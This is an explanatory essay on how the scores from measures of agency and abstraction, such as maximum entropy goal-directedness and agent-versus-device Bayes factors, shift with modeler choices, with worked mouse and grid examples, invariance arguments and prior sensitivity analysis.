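# Robustness and invariance checks for measures of agency and abstraction

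## What agency and abstraction measures compute, and what the modeler must choose

An agency measure is a formula or algorithm that takes a model or a record of a system and returns a number for how agent-like or goal-directed the system is. Abstraction measures assess how good a high-level description of a system is compared with a more detailed one, or whether two observers must end up with the same high-level description. Both kinds of measure need inputs that the system does not determine, and their output can change with those inputs. Robustness and invariance checks are methods for finding out how much the output changes, and for rejecting measures whose output changes when it should not.

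*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it moves one way or the other. Suppose it gets the cheese in eight trials out of ten. Most people would say that it wants the cheese. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs a record of what the mouse did, a candidate goal, a way to turn that goal into predictions, and something to compare those predictions with.

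### When a goal is worth ascribing

Most agency measures formalise an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies for predicting a chess-playing computer's next move. A predictor who takes the physical stance starts from the machine's physical state and traces the energy through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. A predictor who takes the design stance ignores the physics and follows the program, assuming that every part works as designed. A predictor who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational player with information and goals, and works out what such a player would do. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was practical for the best chess programs, even in 1971. He also gave the example of a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone who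 ascribes to the mouse a desire to eat and a desire to avoid the cat can predict where it will go without knowing anything about its training.

An obvious worry about explaining behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires is that it works on everything. Dennett (1981) raised this worry in *True Believers*, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we would expect it to stay where it is, and it does. Dennett answered that the ascription adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. So a goal is worth ascribing when it improves prediction over what the predictor could manage without it, and many of the formulas in this area are attempts to measure that improvement.

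How well someone's behavior can be predicted depends on the predictor. Dennett reports an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, and asked whether humans would then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have done it with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market would have reacted in the same way to each. On Dennett's account, the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free, but the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". Even if he is right, a formula still has to specify the predictor: what it observes, which explanations it considers, and how plausible it finds them at the start.

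### The basic tools

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The mouse's policy is roughly "towards the cheese with probability 0.8, away from it with probability 0.2". Those two numbers form a *probability distribution*, a set of weights that add up to one, with one weight for each possible outcome. A *utility function*, the usual way to represent a goal formally, assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Here the number is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

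The *log-likelihood* of a record under a hypothesis is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis assigns to that record. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. For ten trials with eight successes, the hypothesis "towards the cheese with probability 0.8" has a log-likelihood of 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 = −5.00, or −0.50 per trial. Coin-flipping has 10 ln 0.5 = −6.93, or −0.69 per trial. The difference is 0.19 nats per trial (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). This is also the mouse's score on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure by MacDermott and colleagues of how well the hypothesis that a system pursues a given goal predicts its actions, compared with a uniform guess. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

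*Entropy* is the average unpredictability of a distribution. It is 0.69 nats for a fair coin, 0.50 for the mouse that succeeds eight times in ten, and zero for the mouse that never misses. MEG uses entropy because a goal and a level of success alone do not determine behaviour when there are many possible actions. MacDermott and colleagues choose the highest-entropy policy that reaches the given level of success because it assumes as little else as possible.

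A *causal model* is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities that link them. For the mouse, an arrow runs from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, and arrows run from both to whether the mouse eats. The arrows show which variables an intervention can affect. For example, turning the mouse around by hand affects whether it eats but not where the cheese is.

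A *latent variable* is one that an observer never sees but includes in a model to explain the observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a die's unknown bias. Once an observer knows the bias, earlier rolls carry no further information about later ones. Similarly, once the observer knows the temperature of a gas, one chunk of the gas carries no further information about a distant chunk. For the mouse, hunger might be such a variable if the misses tend to come in runs.

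### The kinds of measure

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two of Dennett's stances in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device directly by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it optimises. Their program takes the path of a triangle moving among coloured balloons on a grid, computes how likely the path is under each kind of description, and returns the probability that the triangle is an agent.

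Other measures score a goal without comparing it to a device explanation. MEG scores a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead tests whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. In its example, a mouse on ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse counts as an agent if it changes its policy after learning that the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not count, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

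The best-known score for abstractions is used to compare a detailed description of a system with a coarse-graining, which merges many detailed states into fewer. In the original theory of causal emergence, as described in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), the modeler sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and computes how much the next state reveals about the state it was set to. The system counts as causally emergent when the coarse-graining scores higher than the detailed description.

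Wentworth and Lorell consider two observers whose models make identical predictions using different latent variables. They ask when the first observer can be sure that their variable is a function of the second's, whatever the second's may be, and they call a variable with this guarantee a natural latent.

### What the modeler supplies

Take the mouse again, and go through the inputs roughly in the order in which a modeler has to settle them.

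The modeler must first choose a boundary that determines what counts as "the mouse". The animal's nose turns a smell into a direction, and the modeler can count the nose as part of the mouse or as part of the surroundings that supply it with a direction. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) showed that moving a processing step across this boundary changes basic quantities such as the optimal value function, which gives the expected reward under the best policy. The modeler must also choose a boundary in time. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt. Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat together with its designers does adapt, because designers who knew of the change would have built the thermostat differently. A mouse acting on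 fixed habit is like the thermostat alone, but it may count as adapting if the modeler includes the weeks of training that formed the habit.

The modeler must also choose which variables the goals refer to. If the mouse never misses and goals are defined on whether it eats, its MEG is 0.69. If goals are defined only on which square it ends up in, the same mouse scores zero, because it goes left half the time and right half the time, and no fixed preference for a square predicts that better than a coin flip. The opposite mistake is to let goals refer to the mouse's own movements, which brings back the problem with the lectern. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, given a rich enough set of utility functions.

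Even after fixing the variables, the modeler must choose the level of detail. If the record allows for three moves (left, right and staying put) instead of two, a uniform guess gives each move a probability of one third, and the faultless mouse's score rises from 0.69 to 1.10 although its behavior hasn't changed. In the theory of causal emergence, the level of detail is itself under test, and *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the selection of the coarse-graining as part of the theory.

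The modeler must also choose the hypothesis class, the set of candidate explanations. If goals concern only the cheese, there are effectively three: to get it, to avoid it, or to be indifferent to it. If the modeler also allows input-output rules, the class includes "turn towards the smell", which predicts a faultless mouse exactly as well as "get the cheese" does. The numbers of goals and rules can differ greatly. The experiments of Orseau and colleagues had four goals and about 10^14 deterministic device rules.

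When the observed behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, their relative odds depend entirely on the prior, the weights the modeler gave them before observing any behaviour. If the only two hypotheses are "get the cheese" and "turn towards the smell", and both predict every move equally well, the odds between them after a thousand trials are the same as at the start. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior probability of one half each. The causal emergence score makes a similar assumption by weighting all starting states equally, which Hoel acknowledges some researchers have criticised.

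Real mice make mistakes, so the modeler also needs a model of imperfect behaviour. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action most of the time and otherwise picks at random among the remaining actions. MEG uses a policy under which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. With two moves and one size of cheese, both assumptions can fit the same behaviour. If the cheese varies in size, only MEG's policy predicts that the mouse will miss small pieces more often than large ones.

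The modeler must also choose a baseline to compare the goal against. For a mouse that makes no mistakes, the goal of getting the cheese gains 0.69 nats per trial over a coin flip, but nothing over the rule "turn towards the smell". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead compares policies drawn at random with policies that are near-optimal for randomly drawn reward functions.

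### Number, ranking and verdict

Changing one of these inputs may alter the score, the order in which a measure ranks several systems, or the verdict that someone draws from the score, such as "agent" or "not an agent". One of these can change without the others. For example, converting nats to bits multiplies every score by 1.44 but does not change the ranking or the verdict.

In a less trivial case, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies in a small grid world with a cliff, once using the reward the task specified and once using the best-fitting utility function a small neural network could find. A policy with an error rate of 0.1 scored 2.4 with the specified reward and 26.1 with the fitted utility function; a policy with an error rate of 0.5 scored 0.20 and 2.9. The fitted scores are more than ten times higher, but up to an error rate of 0.7 the policies rank in the same order under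 both methods, with fewer errors scoring higher.

Their other experiment, which compared optimal policies for goal regions of different lengths, gave less consistent results. Under the task's own reward, the policy for a region two squares long scored 21.4 and the policy for a region four squares long scored 18.9. With the wider hypothesis class, the order reversed, and they scored 32.1 and 35.4 respectively. This happened because the policy for the longer region heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like a very good policy for a narrower goal that is harder to achieve. Rankings across different tasks are even less reliable, since MEG can grow with the number of decisions. For example, the error-prone policy in the cliff world, which scored 2.4, ranks above a mouse that never misses.

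The modeler's choices can also reverse the verdict on whether a system is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues show that their mouse example and that of Kenton and colleagues have the same causal structure, but only one includes extra variables for the mechanisms behind the probabilities. *Discovering Agents* gives an algorithm that finds an agent in that version and none in the other. In one of the paths that Orseau and colleagues tested, a triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards another. The negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 64.5 for the device explanation, 92.1 for an agent with a single permanent goal, and 30.3 for an agent that may switch goals. With equal priors, the triangle is almost certainly a device if the modeler considers only agents with permanent goals, but almost certainly an agent if goals may switch.

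Suppose, though, that the modeler redraws the boundary, refines the variables and replaces the prior, and the mouse comes out goal-directed every time. Accounts differ on what this shows. For Dennett, it presumably shows something about the mouse, since how well the intentional stance works is a matter of fact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) defends the contrary position that a score only indicates the fit between a formal model and a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a set of prior commitments, including the boundary and the causal variables. Agreement can also come from a choice the modeler never varied. A modeler who tries fifty models of how mice make mistakes, always with a coin flip as the baseline, may well get the same verdict fifty times without testing the mouse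 against the rule "turn towards the smell".

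## Invariance requirements on a definition of goal-directedness

Some of the inputs a modeler supplies to a measure of goal-directedness are only notation. For example, a modeler can give a mouse +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, but +10 and 0 would describe the same desire. An invariance requirement tests whether the measure depends on such choices. The tester changes the description in a way that leaves the goal or the system as it was, recomputes the score, and rejects the measure if the score has changed. This test requires no data and no prior agreement about which systems are agents, and it often takes only a few lines of algebra.

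### A constant that should not matter

*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (Adam Shimi, 2021) proposes four numbers to describe how a system relates to a possible goal: the complexity of the goal, how often the system reaches it, how quickly it does so compared with an optimal policy, and how well the goal explains the system's actions. To get the last number, Shimi trains a second policy to pursue the goal until it does clearly better than random moves. The training yields an action-value function, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state. At each step, the formula subtracts the value of the system's action from the value of the best action, then divides the difference by the value of the best action. The average over an episode measures how far the system departs from pursuing the goal.

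John Wentworth, co-author of *Natural Latents*, objected in the comments that adding the same constant to every action value leaves the preferences between actions unchanged but changes the denominator. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 8, the deviation is 0.2. Adding 90 to both values reduces it to 0.02. Shimi's reward is −1 for every step away from the goal and 0 on arrival, so the action values are negative. If the best action is worth −5 and the system picks one worth −7, the formula as Wentworth quotes it gives the worse action a negative deviation, 2/(−5) = −0.4.

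Dividing by the gap between the best and the worst action fixes this fault, because adding a constant or changing the units does not alter the resulting ratio. But the ratio then depends on the value of the worst action. In the first example, the deviation is still 0.2 when the worst action is worth 0, but it falls to 0.002 if the modeler adds an action worth −990 that the system never takes.

Wentworth objected not only to the constant but also to the use of maximums and averages rather than, say, a logarithm or a weighted average. He argued that if several conflicting formulas look equally plausible, at least one is wrong, and their author does not yet understand the concept well enough to quantify it. In Wentworth's view, a formula that leaves such choices open is only a proxy, just as presses of an approval button are a proxy for how good an AI's actions are. A proxy may work well enough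 until someone optimises for it. For example, a search for the representation of a goal that best "explains" a system could return one with an enormous constant.

Shimi at first defended the formulas as a productive starting point, but admitted having no argument that they captured everything relevant to goal-directedness. After a private conversation with Wentworth, Shimi also conceded that the intuitive arguments for a definition are like a set of equations, and that presenting one solution as *the* solution is misleading if the equations have many. Shimi then set out to find arguments that would leave only one solution, and later cited the post as an example of rushing into an ad-hoc formula.

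The exchange also led to Wentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021), which imagines the statistician Karl Pearson proposing the squared correlation coefficient as a measure of how much information one variable contains about another. An invariance requirement would rule this measure out. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let Y be X squared. X determines Y completely, yet their squared correlation is 0. If the three values of X are only codes, the measure should not depend on which code goes with which case, but swapping the codes 0 and 1 while keeping Y fixed raises the squared correlation to 0.75. Mutual information, which measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, is 0.64 nats under both codings.

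A reader asked Wentworth why there should be only one correct metric. Wentworth answered that a set of requirements can legitimately pick out a family of answers, just as the solutions to an equation can form a sphere, provided that the family matches the intuitive concept. This softens the original demand by allowing the arguments to leave some choices free, but only those that the intuitive concept also leaves free.

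### How MEG removes the choice of units

MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG so that the units of a utility function could not affect the score. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a utility function and find every level of average utility that some policy can attain. The mouse can average anything from −1, if it always misses the cheese, to +1.
2. For each level, consider all the policies that average exactly that much, and keep the one with the highest entropy. Together these policies cover every degree of competence, so a system does not have to be optimal to score well.
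3. For each policy kept, compute the average log-probability it gives to the actions the system actually takes. Keep the best result.
4. Subtract the average log-probability under a uniform guess, which is −ln n when there are n actions. If the system makes several decisions, sum over them in steps 3 and 4.

In symbols, where π is the system's policy and π′ ranges over the policies kept in step 2:

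MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The average E is over the situations s and actions d that π produces, and the sum is over decisions.

For a single decision, all the policies kept in step 2 have the same form. The probability of action d in situation s is

exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of taking d in s, the sum runs over the available actions d′, and β is a number called the rationality parameter. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best action, and when β is negative it favours bad ones. Trying every level of utility therefore amounts to trying every value of β. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the predictive score, as β changes, equals the system's average utility minus the predictor's. The search therefore stops at a predictor that does exactly as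 well as the system.

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The predictor goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 0.8 when β = ln 2. At that value, the predictor matches the mouse's policy, so the score is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats.

Replacing the utility function U with aU + b, where a is not zero, does not change the score. A policy has average utility u under the old function exactly when it has average utility au + b under the new one. Step 2 therefore sorts the policies into the same groups, with different labels, and keeps the same policy from each group. Steps 3 and 4 do not use the utilities.

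Adding b to every utility multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the predictor's formula by e^(βb), which cancels. Multiplying the utilities by a has the same effect as multiplying the rationality parameter β by a. Since step 3 tries every value of β, the best value is divided by a and the prediction doesn't change. For example, doubling the mouse's utilities changes the best β from ln 2 to (ln 2)/2, and the prediction stays at 0.8. MacDermott and colleagues extend the argument to sequences of decisions by working backwards from the last one.

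A simpler method is to put the utility function straight into the formula with β fixed at 1. Researchers often do something like this in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that always gets the cheese. Its average log-probability is −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2. The mouse appears more goal-directed towards the doubled utility function, although both functions describe the same goal.

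Running the same calculation for the 80% mouse moves the score in the other direction:

- with utilities of ±1: 0.8 × (−0.127) + 0.2 × (−2.127) = −0.53
- with utilities of ±2: 0.8 × (−0.018) + 0.2 × (−4.018) = −0.82

Larger utilities make the predictor more confident, which improves its score if the mouse never errs but lowers it if the mouse errs one time in five. A coin flip scores −0.69, so the hypothesis that this mouse wants cheese beats a coin flip in one set of units and loses to it in the other, even though only the notation has changed.

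Wentworth showed a similar way to convert any utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of a description in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines whether those bits could measure how strongly an action optimises, and finds that each extra bit is one extra unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the score.

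### Which changes deserve invariance

There is a strong case that a goal-directedness score should not change when the agent's utility function is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The choices determine that function only up to these two changes, so a score that varied with either would depend on something other than the agent's preferences.

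The theorem covers total utility, but it is easy to misapply to per-step reward. In Shimi's setup, the reward is −1 per step until the system reaches the goal. Adding 2 to the reward at every step turns −1 into +1, so the best policy is now never to reach the goal. A measure should respond to that change because the goal is different.

MEG's invariance also goes too far. The proof holds for negative a, so swapping the utilities of getting and missing the cheese reverses the goal but leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that runs away from the cheese eight times in ten scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than random.

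Renaming actions should not change a measure of goal-directedness, and it doesn't change MEG, which doesn't use their names. Splitting one action into two with identical effects does change MEG, because the uniform guess depends on the number of actions, even though the split seems as harmless as renaming.

It is harder to judge whether a score should change when the time steps get finer. A modeler could record the mouse's run as two half-steps instead of one step. If the mouse could turn round halfway and would then miss the cheese, the finer record contains a second real decision, and a faultless mouse's MEG rises from 0.69 to 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues would accept this rise, since they interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, and larger decision problems offer more of it. If the mouse can't turn round, the second half-step has only one available action, so it adds ln 1 = 0 and the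 score stays at 0.69. Dividing by the number of decisions would keep the first mouse at 0.69, but it would lower the second mouse to 0.35 because of a half-step in which it had no choice. Neither version is invariant in both cases, so the modeler has to decide which case matters more.

A still stronger requirement is that the measure depend only on the order of the outcomes, not on how far apart they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power meets this requirement. It takes the probability of doing at least as well by default and converts it to bits. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the probability of doing at least as well as the second-best is 2/8, so achieving the second-best counts as two bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that second place out of three should count for more when it is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than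 last. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that an order alone gives no way to add or average scores across time steps. The modeler can only pick out a quantile, such as the median, and which quantile to use is a new free choice.

### When the requirements leave only expected utility

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, posted in August 2023, asked how many reasonable requirements a measure could meet at once. It considers a default distribution over outcomes, the distribution that results from an action, and a utility function. There are six formal requirements:

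- small changes in the inputs never make the score jump
- multiplying the utilities by a positive number changes nothing
- adding a constant to the utilities changes nothing
- an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero
- an action with higher expected utility always scores higher
- choosing between two actions at random gives the corresponding average of their scores

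The sequel proves that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility, in some choice of units, with the default set to zero. The averaging requirement makes an action's score the average of some number attached to each outcome. Because higher expected utility must always score higher, those averages rank all gambles as expected utility does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the numbers must then be the original utilities, up to a positive factor and a constant. The zero requirement fixes the constant.

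For the mouse, with a coin flip as the default, one such measure is the gain in average utility divided by the difference in utility between getting and missing the cheese. The 80% mouse scores 0.6/2 = 0.3, which is just the rise in its success rate from 0.5 to 0.8 and can be computed without a theory of optimisation. The choice of units could in principle depend on the default and the utilities in a more interesting way, so the sequel treats the theorem as only moderately strong evidence against finding a useful measure that meets all six requirements.

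At least one requirement must therefore be dropped, and some are easier to give up than others. Yudkowsky's measure keeps the averaging requirement but can give the worse of two actions a higher score. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble split evenly between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits. One reader of the sequel doubted that this is a fault. If an honest job pays better than a robbery that is very hard to get away with, someone who wants only money should take the job, but the robbery might still be the greater feat of optimisation. On that view, the measure should track difficulty, and requiring it to follow expected utility is a mistake.

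Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the averaging requirement. His score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce a result at least as good. The sequel measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and proves that the resulting score meets the other five requirements. But this divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the order the sequel uses, the 80% mouse scores 0.22 and the faultless mouse scores infinity. In the reverse order they score 0.19 and 0.69, the same as their MEG scores. The order is a free choice of the kind Wentworth objected to in Shimi's formulas. Both orders give scores that are invariant under rescaling, so that requirement gives no reason to prefer one.

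The MEG of a mixture of policies also need not equal the average of their individual scores. A policy that always approaches the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, but tossing a coin to choose between them produces random behaviour, which scores zero. This seems right for a measure of goal-directedness, because an agent that pursues opposite goals at random is not, on average, strongly directed at either.

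### Transforming the task

The same idea can test a system instead of a formula. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the layout of mazes without changing their difficulty, and checked whether a language model navigated them equally well. If its performance varied with the layout, the model's navigation would be at fault, since the scoring treats the versions alike.

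The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It received each maze in full, as text, and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. Arghal and colleagues used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities. They generated ten random grids for each combination, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each. Their main score was accuracy, the share of moves that an optimal route could include. They also made four altered versions of every grid: a mirror image, a 90-degree rotation, a transposition (rows become columns), and a version with the start and goal swapped.

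Accuracy fell as the task got harder, from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no internal walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The four transformations had no detectable effect. Across the 300 pairs of grids, the largest effect on accuracy or success rate was 0.109 (p = 0.179), for accuracy when the start and goal changed places. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour depends on information relevant to the task and not on incidental features of the grid.

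That conclusion may be too strong for the test used. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test detects a consistent shift in one direction between paired results. But a model might navigate well when the goal is on its right and badly when it is on its left. If the random grids place the goal on each side equally often, mirroring them helps the model on half the grids and hurts it on the other half, so the test would probably miss even a large bias. A more direct check would compare the absolute differences within pairs with those between repeated runs on the same grid.

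The model was less steady when the maze contained a useless object. In one maze, Arghal and colleagues had it fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without, but with 100 pairs of runs, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

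The hypothesis class determines how a goal-directedness score should treat these detours. If the only candidate goal is to reach the marked square, the detours are errors and lower the score. If the candidates include reaching the square while collecting keys, some of those moves count as evidence of a goal.

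## Varying the prior in an agent-or-device comparison

An invariance requirement can keep the units of a utility function from affecting a score, but it can't determine how plausible each goal is before anyone observes the system. The modeler has to choose those prior weights. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other defensible weights to see whether the conclusion changes. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al.) suits this analysis because it reports log-likelihoods for each tested path under both the agent and device explanations, so anyone can redo the last step with a different prior.

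### From a path to a probability

In their experiments, the triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenter chooses, on a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The program turns the path into a probability in four steps.

1. The program first computes how likely the path is if the triangle is a device. A device responds only to its last move and to what lies in front of it, which is a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 possible contexts. In each context the device has some probability of making each of the four moves, and the program averages over all possible sets of probabilities, giving them equal weight.
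2. It then computes how likely the path is if the triangle is an agent. For each balloon, it works out the best moves from every square. It allows for random errors by averaging over all error rates from 0 to 1, and then averages over the four balloons, with a weight of one quarter each.
3. It gives devices and agents a prior probability of one half each, and assumes that there is no third possibility.
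4. It applies Bayes' rule. If A is the result for agents and D the result for devices, the probability of an agent is A / (A + D).

Suppose the triangle is already moving right along a corridor, with the magenta balloon far ahead and the others behind it, and it moves right ten more times. Every move is the best one for reaching the magenta balloon. An agent with error rate e makes ten best moves in a row with probability (1 − e)^10, which averages 1/11 over all error rates. Multiplying by the magenta balloon's weight of one quarter gives 1/44, and the other balloons add almost nothing. The average probability that a device makes the same move all ten times in the same context is 1/286. The odds are therefore 286 to 44, or 6.5 to 1, that the triangle is an agent.

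Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability, meant to reflect the observer's background knowledge. On that view, changing the prior amounts to changing the observer, and a sensitivity analysis shows which observers would reach the same verdict.

### Tipping points

In one of the published trajectories, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The negative log-likelihood of this path is 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents (lower is better). The difference of 6.85 nats means the path is e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent explanation. Multiplying this ratio, called the Bayes factor, by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, so with even prior odds the probability of an agent is 99.9%.

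Solving the same equation for the prior at which agent and device are equally probable gives a tipping point of 940 to 1 in favour of a device. The verdict reverses only for an observer whose prior odds are higher than that. Someone who drew the triangle at random from a thousand objects, knowing that exactly one seeks balloons, would start at 999 to 1 and should still narrowly favour a device. An observer who wants to be 95% sure before calling anything an agent needs posterior odds of 19 to 1, which lowers the tipping point to about 50 to 1.

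*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces this reversal to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. If a subject guesses random digits from 0 to 9, each correct guess multiplies the odds in favour of extrasensory perception by ten. After three correct guesses, anyone who started with odds below one in a thousand can still reject it. After twenty, only someone who started below one in 10^20 can. Believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior, but each can say which side of the threshold their own prior is on and defend that choice.

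Medical research uses related checks. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, recommends planning sensitivity analyses over a range of reasonable priors. Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025), in *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, simulated a cancer trial with 420 patients and added a control group of 100 outside patients. Starting from 1.00 and moving in steps of 0.01, they lowered a number that controls how closely the outside patients should resemble the trial's own control group. Lower values make the analysis rely more on the outside patients. The evidence for a benefit first met their criterion at 0.25. Readers can then judge whether the two groups are similar enough to justify that value.

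In another trajectory, the triangle takes 66 moves to reach the blue balloon, when the shortest route takes 36. The device explanation scores 83.53 and the agent explanation 72.04, so the agent explanation leads by 11.49 nats and the tipping-point prior is about 98,000 to 1. This is far higher than the tipping point for the trajectory with no detours. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the inefficient route. The lead measures how much evidence the path provides that the triangle is an agent, and a long, difficult path can provide a lot of evidence even if the agent is clumsy. Ranking systems by their tipping points therefore doesn't rank them by how goal-directed they are. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, however, does use a ratio of this kind as its score, also with equal prior odds.

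### Changing the weights inside each class

So far only the odds between agents and devices have varied, but the program also needs weights for the goals. Orseau and colleagues used four goals, which might favor the agent explanation unfairly, since a real triangle could be heading for many other things. Suppose the modeler allows 100 equally weighted goals, including the original four. Each balloon's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/100, so the probability of the path under the agent explanation falls by a factor of at most 25 (ln 25, or 3.2 nats), and by less if any of the new goals also fits. For the straight run, the agent explanation still leads by at least 3.6 nats, with a tipping point of about 38 to 1, and with even prior odds the probability of an agent is at least 97%. The modeler would need about 3,800 goals to erase the lead, whereas a 20-by-20 grid with a separate goal for every square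 has only 400.

Weights can also favour the agent explanation, and they favour it most when all the weight is on the goal that fits the path best. Compared with weighting four goals equally, this adds at most ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the log Bayes factor for the agent explanation. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) attributes the general version of this calculation to the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery, who used it to find the largest Bayes factor that any prior within a hypothesis could produce.

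The weights given to devices can matter more. In the corridor, averaging over all sets of move probabilities gives each move a probability equal to the number of times the device has made it in that context plus one, divided by the number of visits to that context plus four. The first move right gets a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, and the third 3/6. The program learns slowly because its prior gives little weight to devices that always do the same thing. A modeler who expects devices to be consistent could add a tenth to each move's count instead of one. The probability of ten moves right then rises from 1/286 to about 1/8.5, and the odds change from 6.5 to 1 in favor of an agent to about 5 to 1 in favor of a device.

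The modeler could make agents more consistent too, by assuming that they rarely err. If neither agents nor devices ever err, the two explanations tie, because guessing the right balloon out of four is as hard as guessing the right move out of four. Orseau and colleagues report results only for the uniform prior over move probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the 6.85-nat lead on the straight run would remain under a prior that favours consistent devices. The lead would shrink when the triangle repeats a move in the same context, and grow when it makes different moves in the same context.

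Bayes factors have the same weakness in much simpler problems. *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* (Lovric, 2025) considers a test of whether an average differs from zero, with 50 observations and a p-value of 0.046. The alternative hypothesis needs a prior for how large the difference might be. If that prior has a standard deviation of 0.8, the data favour a difference. If it is 1.5, they favour no difference, by a factor of 1.47. The result reverses at a standard deviation of 0.99. Both priors are reasonable, and the prior odds between the two hypotheses are even in each case.

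### A path that no single goal explains

On the path where the triangle turns from one balloon to another, the device explanation scores 64.5 nats and an agent with one permanent goal scores 92.1, where lower is better. Devices lead by 27.7 nats, so a prior would have to favour agents by about a trillion to one to cancel the lead. Changing the weights of the four goals can reduce that lead by at most 1.4 nats. A modeler who tried every possible set of weights would conclude that the device verdict was extremely secure.

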